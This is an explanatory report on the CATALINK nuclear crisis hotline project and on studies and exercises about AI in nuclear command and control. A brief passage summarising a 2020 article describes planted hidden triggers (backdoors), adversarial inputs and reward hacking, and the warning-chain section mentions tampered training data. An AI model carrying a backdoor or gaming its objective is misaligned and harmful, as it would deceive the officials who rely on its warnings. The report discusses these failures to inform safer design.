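The partners expected the first Puck prototype to cost $10–12 million and take 12 months. They budgeted for ROCCS separately:

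| Period | Work on ROCCS | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0–6 | Check regulations, design the relay, simulate the network, build a prototype with fewer than 10 nodes | $1–2 million |
| Months 6–12 | Develop the radio network and try it with 100 nodes | $7–10 million |
| Months 12–24 | Test 1,000 nodes around the world and launch with nine to 14 states | $10 million |

The two budgets may cover some of the same staff or work, so adding them could count some costs twice. The timetable was also politically optimistic, since it allowed two years for every nuclear-armed state to join a system that none had requested.

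### Would leaders trust it and use it?

Adversaries may distrust the device. The partners proposed letting each government inspect the design and build its own Pucks, with a neutral manufacturer, open to audit, supplying countries that lack the necessary factories. They also wanted countries without nuclear weapons to sponsor the project, so that it would not look American. This is a good answer for the Puck but a weaker one for ROCCS, which states would have to own jointly, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. Encryption would stop a hostile partner from reading a message but not from blocking it, so the design relies on having other paths.

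Leaders may also fear that using a hotline looks weak. The 2020 report acknowledges this fear but does not address it directly. The rehearsals it recommends might help a little by making contact routine, but in the Taiwan scenario both leaders would still know who had sent the first message.

A rarely used system may fail, or its users may forget how it works. To prevent this, the partners proposed a daily test signal, regular training and rehearsed exchanges between senior officials. The American and Russian risk reduction centres, whose daily exchanges Steins (2025) cites in *Securing the Signal*, are a precedent. But the workshop participants recognised that users would struggle to stay familiar with a channel reserved for emergencies, and that a small group of users would miss faults in open-source software that a large public would find.

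Criminals might want secure devices too. The 2020 report says only that the project must address this to be politically viable. Grosse gave a fuller answer alongside the code, which is on the software-sharing site GitHub (n2vi/*hotline*). Anyone may copy the designs for any purpose, but a copy can't connect to CATALINK without keys from the national authorities. This protects the leaders' network but doesn't prevent criminals from building their own.

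A harder problem is that hotlines can fail in ways that better encryption would not prevent. American and Russian forces in Syria had a working line to keep out of each other's way, but Steins writes that Russia began using it for vague threats. When Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, the Americans replied that they were staying. Russia misread their intent and attacked anyway, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded. China did not respond to American contact after the surveillance balloon incident of 2023. Steins wants governments to agree on rules for using hotlines, including a promise to answer at any hour, and to add biometric checks against AI-generated impersonation. A fingerprint or iris scanner would make impersonation harder, but it would also add parts to a device that is protected mainly by having few of them.

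Officials and experts from countries including the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan discussed such doubts at a London workshop in May 2023. Wehsener and Mishra (2023) report in *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* that participants agreed existing channels were inadequate. But some suggested updating those channels, such as the line between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries, before moving to anything like CATALINK. Others thought that some governments may want risk because they benefit from it, or that a new system might be more useful between military commanders. In the code notes, Grosse instead says that only leaders and their designated successors should have access, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat the purpose.

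### What became of CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology began by publishing background papers in late 2020. Steven Miller wrote on the history of hotlines, Salma Shaheen on norms for communication, and Moon Chung-in and Boo Seung-Chan on the hotlines between the two Koreas. A 2022 atlas of existing hotlines showed no channel linking all the nuclear-armed states.

IST later added the Broker, which sits between the Puck and the networks and chooses a path for each message. In the version shown in London, messages travel over normal links when these work, with ROCCS as the backup. This should make a first version easier to deploy, since two governments could try Pucks before anyone builds a global mesh.

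n2vi describes the code for the only known prototype as a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages and is "still a long way from a product ready for real-world use". There are no published results from a hardened Puck, a large mesh or the international teams of hackers that IST plans to invite to attack the system. The European Leadership Network, a think tank that works with IST, has described the project as past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. Judging by the code, states could study the design but could not yet test a finished system.

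Governments have shown interest, mostly in the general idea. Britain, France and the United States said in July 2022 that they were ready to work on secure channels between the capitals of nuclear-weapon states. The following January, however, Mishra (2023) found in *Nuclear Crisis Communications* that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken no concrete steps. Mishra proposed that they set up a working group with the Stockholm Initiative, a group of 16 states that promotes disarmament. IST started a working group that October, but its members were scholars, practitioners and technical experts. The same month, South Korea announced that a hotline with Japan and the United States was running, three months after the three countries had agreed on it. They were already partners, but willing governments can evidently set up a hotline much faster than CATALINK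 has progressed.

CATALINK's firmest backers are Switzerland and Germany, neither of which has nuclear weapons of its own. Germany announced a grant in July 2022, and in January 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) said that both governments would continue their political and financial support through 2027. IST has also briefed states with and without nuclear weapons. It released a short film about the hotline in December 2025 and held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026. Reiner interviewed Grosse for the participants before the workshop.

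No state is known to have adopted CATALINK. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (April 2026) still describes adoption as something states may choose, and lists technical development, diplomatic coalitions and public understanding as the next steps. The design makes it plausible that engineers could build a small, inspectable hotline from mostly existing parts, but it can't show that a frightened leader would use the hotline or believe the reply.

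## Studies and exercises on AI in nuclear command and control

### The 39% estimate

At the October 2019 workshop on CATALINK, Alexa Wehsener, a research analyst at T4GS, gave a talk called "NC3 Meets Deep Learning". Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple units to find patterns in data. Two weeks later, Wehsener and Reiner published an estimate of how much of the American command system could use deep learning.

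Reiner and Wehsener write in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019) that T4GS identified about 99 NC3 systems from unclassified sources. After interviewing specialists in AI and NC3, it judged about 39% of them, or roughly 39 systems, to be plausible candidates for deep learning. The percentage is a share of the systems T4GS identified, not of all American NC3. Reiner and Wehsener then applied it to the highest estimate of the total, 240 systems, and got "93-plus". Applying it to the lowest estimate, 107, gives about 42.

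This calculation assumes that the systems T4GS couldn't identify resemble those it could. If there are 240 systems, the true share could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 141 is suitable, to 75%, if all of them are. The count also left out space systems, which the authors considered prime candidates.

The three named examples are a terminal that receives low-frequency emergency messages, equipment in submarine radio rooms and a satellite service. All three carry messages and play no part in deciding to launch. Deep learning might help them process signals or adjust frequencies. No designer had told the authors about any plan to install deep learning in these systems, so the 39% reflects what interviewees thought was technically plausible in 2019.

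C4ISRNET's *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems* (2020) repeats the estimate and describes how such software can fail. An attacker could plant a hidden trigger during training, alter an input slightly to cause a wrong answer, or infer a model's training data from its answers. A model may also learn to score well without doing its job, which engineers call reward hacking. The article adds that an adversary who doubts a command system may act sooner in a crisis, and that fear of falling behind could start a race to install AI. Both effects depend on what rivals believe, so they could occur even if the software worked well.

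### The argument against an American "dead hand"

Reiner and Wehsener were replying to "America Needs a Dead Hand", in which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Lowther and McGiffin argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. The title referred to a system that could launch even if nobody were left to give the order.

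Reiner and Wehsener agreed that gaps in American NC3 needed attention, but saw AI's value in helping to identify false alarms and missed attacks, process data faster and flag unusual activity. Because older kinds of AI had been part of American and Russian warning systems since the Cold War, they thought the useful questions were where to add more, how much, and at what risk. They also pointed out that Perimetr, the Soviet system usually cited as a dead hand, kept humans involved.

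They warned that errors may accumulate as information passes through many learning systems, a serious problem that they did not solve. Suppose 93 systems each handle a piece of information and each makes a mistake one time in 1,000, independently of the others. At least one mistake would occur about 9% of the time. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, but an engineer would have to know which ones were not. The authors wanted more Silicon Valley experts to work on such questions. T4GS earned its income by bringing those experts together with officials, which gave it an interest in this advice but doesn't make the advice wrong.

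### The 2023 exercise

The US State Department's arms control bureau later sponsored a study that put some of these questions to players in a simulated crisis. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the study's roundtables, workshops on both coasts and tabletop exercise. Participants included senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, and AI researchers, particularly safety specialists.

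In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The designers brought in AI by stages:

1. AI enters nuclear command, and an adversary matches or overtakes the players' country.
2. AI combines several sources into a single stream of data.
3. The stream feeds software that advises the leader, and an adversary then attacks this software.
4. The software also advises on targets.

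Players trusted human advisers more than machines. Some said that decision makers have learned how much to doubt a human source but not an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate human intelligence reports. The AI researchers questioned whether the fictional systems were realistic, while the policymakers distrusted them because they were hard to understand. Researchers used "explainable" to refer to techniques for making a model's workings visible, while policymakers used it to mean that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer.

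Trust also depended on the task. Players mostly accepted CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties, but argued over DialY, which estimated the risk of escalation. Some would have left the AI running during the crisis to see how accurate it was, without acting on its advice. Technical players generally thought it safer for software to suggest ideas for people to check than to confirm ideas people already had.

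An exercise like this can reveal problems that nobody planned to study, such as the two meanings of "explainable", but it can't show how often real leaders would reject a machine's advice. The script included an attack on the advice software, which gave players a good reason to distrust it. The researchers left measuring the gap in trust to later work. A better test would give half the players an analyst's assessment and the other half the same assessment from a machine.

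Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different if the players had been decision makers with little technical knowledge, because the researchers knew what to ask. They could not say whether more familiarity with AI would increase trust. IST published the study about three months after ChatGPT's release, and officials' attitudes may have changed since.

### Confidence-building measures and the Biden–Xi statement

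The study saw little prospect of a full arms control treaty on AI, partly because states did not yet know what they would gain or lose by accepting limits. It instead proposed four groups of smaller measures, each with steps of varying difficulty.

| Group | An easier step | A harder step |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in weapons and command systems | An official rules out an AI dead hand | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
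| Safety standards and responsible use | The United States sets its own testing standards | Several countries agree on standards and allow inspections |
| Crisis communication | An ambassador messages a counterpart about an AI incident | Leaders talk on a multilateral hotline |
| Education and shared knowledge | Policymakers and diplomats learn about AI and statistics | Adversaries exchange good practice |

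CATALINK would belong to the third group. The second group involves a trade-off, because sharing test methods with an adversary may prevent an accidental war but may also help the adversary build better weapons. Technical participants thought states could agree on common benchmarks without revealing sensitive methods. They also suggested zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that can prove a fact about a program without revealing the program. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the program they had checked was the one in use.

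The study gave as an example of an easier step in the first group a statement by Jack Shanahan, then a US Air Force general, that the United States would not have a dead hand with AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on a similar principle, that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

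The agreement is easy for both countries to accept, since few leaders want to give up this power. It is hard to check because, as a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* observed, verifying it would require knowing how each military uses AI, which both keep secret. It also doesn't address the danger that faulty warning software could sway a president.

### The 2025 primers

IST returned to the subject with money from Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and held a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025. It prepared two primers for the participants and published them that July and September. The primers and the workshop were part of one project, so their agreement adds little evidence for their conclusions.

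*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), covers warning, decision support and targeting. Targeting systems update the target list and send it to the forces after commanders approve it. The authors expect AI to matter most in warning and decision support, and next in targeting, where it could rank new targets, reassign weapons and assess the damage after a strike.

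They also consider it highly likely that work to add the latest AI is already under way. Their best evidence is a 2025 statement in which US Strategic Command identified AI as central to modernising NC3. Their other evidence is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear laboratories, but research at a laboratory doesn't show that AI is being added to command centres. The authors also expect AI in a new naval data link, although they acknowledge that the manufacturer doesn't mention it.

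Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. An AI tool bought for conventional war could therefore influence a nuclear decision without anyone approving it for that purpose. A rule covering only dedicated nuclear systems would not apply to it.

The second primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), describes the AI already in use as narrow, meaning that each program does a specific task. Early-warning software follows rules to identify a launch and sends the result to people for confirmation. A program called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors for the command that defends North American airspace, which previously had to look at separate systems. Other programs predict equipment failures, search satellite images for mobile launchers or analyse messages for signs of rising tension. Mishra and Reiner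 thank Peter Hayes for his insights, so the former partners kept some contact after their joint projects ended.

Mishra and Reiner write that planners have favoured deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. This is a limited safeguard, because a trained neural network can also be deterministic and nobody may be able to predict its output for a new input. The primer also describes expert systems, which apply stored rules and facts, as both deterministic and able to improve with experience, but a system that keeps learning may later give a different output for the same input.

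The primer shows how much official language has changed. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI, whereas Strategic Command said in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This promise is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the information a president receives. But the aim to "accelerate" decisions fits poorly with the views of participants in the 2023 study, who wanted AI to give leaders more time to check for false alarms. A government could use the time software saves either to think longer or to launch sooner.

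### How a warning reaches the president

The primers and the 2023 study make it possible to follow a warning through the American system and see where AI could introduce errors:

1. **Detection.** The sensors may mistake something harmless for a launch, or an adversary may feed them false signals.
2. **Classification.** Software compares the signal with known patterns. It has no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an attacker may have tampered with its training data, as in the scenario "A Bad Model".
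3. **Alert.** The system raises an alert if the signal passes a preset threshold. A low threshold causes more false alarms, and a high one risks missing an attack.
4. **Confirmation.** A second, independent kind of sensor must agree, which is little help if one faulty model interprets the data from both.
5. **Analysis.** Decision-support software calculates the missile's path and compares it with intelligence reports. Staff may see its conclusion without seeing which data produced it.
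6. **Decision.** Officers and then the president decide whether to believe the warning. They may accept a wrong answer because a computer gave it, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject a right one.

Militaries may also use AI to look for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* warns that misreading a change in doctrine or force posture could encourage a country to strike first. Such an error may be harder to catch than a false launch warning, which operators can check against radar.

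The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology and reported that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, since AI can make the information that people rely on less reliable. The report does not present the experts' views as a consensus, but simple arithmetic supports the point. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, and an officer with separate evidence confirms 99% of real alarms and only 5% of false ones, then an alarm the officer confirms is about 17% likely to be real. If the officer sees only the software's conclusion and approves everything, the chance stays at 1%, even with a human in the loop.

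### The April 2025 workshop and IST's later work

More than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups attended the Washington workshop. They discussed four imagined worlds of about 2030, which differed in how widely states used AI in NC3 and how well international rules worked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) sets them out:

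| World | Use of AI in NC3 | International rules | A danger in this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Extensive, but AI may not recommend targets | Strong; seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have signed a declaration | Human checks fail when time is short |
| AI Arms Race | Extensive, including targeting | None | Errors escalate before people can step in |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Mostly logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting, hard to verify | States hedge in secret or slowly come to depend on AI |
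| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Weak | False alarms in a few countries start a war |

For each world, participants considered what would have to happen to bring it about, how AI would affect warning, decision support and targeting, and which safeguards would help. IST published the scenarios and 18 discussion questions without the participants' answers. The scenarios can't show how likely AI errors are, because in three of the four worlds such errors have already caused near misses. In both stable worlds, governments also show restraint because of the near misses. Real governments might draw the opposite lesson, or never learn how close they had come.

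The workshop left out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people, to focus on narrow systems. This kept the discussion close to equipment already in use. But the September primer predicts that teams of AI agents will plan and evaluate courses of action within four or five years, and a program that drafts options for a leader raises different problems from one that classifies heat signals.

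In December 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced an executive committee and four working groups, on competition, views from different countries, technical trends, and norms and governance. The groups have no known published findings. Reiner argued in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2025) that the newest AI would bring vulnerabilities and uncertainty into NC3. In a September 2026 podcast interview, *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, Reiner and Panda (2026) discussed all nine nuclear-armed states and the gap between fast-moving AI and a cautious nuclear culture.

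### Limited adoption or restraint

Few writers now defend letting a machine order a launch, but they disagree about how much AI should be used in the systems that inform the person who makes that decision. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) would be "profoundly wrong", because AI would greatly improve early warning. He would exclude AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Experts brought together by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) also saw useful roles for AI and thought policy could reduce the risks.

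Alice Saltini took a stricter view before co-writing the July 2025 primer. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Saltini urged a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems, partly because people can't see how the networks reach their conclusions. If AI could sharply reduce false alarms, a moratorium would give up that benefit.

Engineers would find such an improvement very hard to prove. If a system runs for ten years without a false alarm, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the chance of one on any given day is below about one in 1,200. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in 10,000 would take 82 years without a false alarm. Simulations are much faster, but they may not resemble a real crisis, when forces are moving and an adversary may be trying to deceive the sensors. This is a strong argument for keeping neural networks away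 from the warnings that reach a president, at least until engineers have better ways to test them. The argument is much weaker against uses such as predicting equipment failures, where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and people can correct them.

Other proposals deal with the nuclear forces. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for new restraints as the United States, China and Russia upgrade their arsenals. Nikita Gryazin, in a July 2026 commentary listed on the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear weapons and emerging technologies programme* page, wants governments to build on the recently signed Rome Declaration by protecting human control and giving leaders more time to decide. More time would remove the main argument for a dead hand and would let staff check the software's warnings against other evidence.
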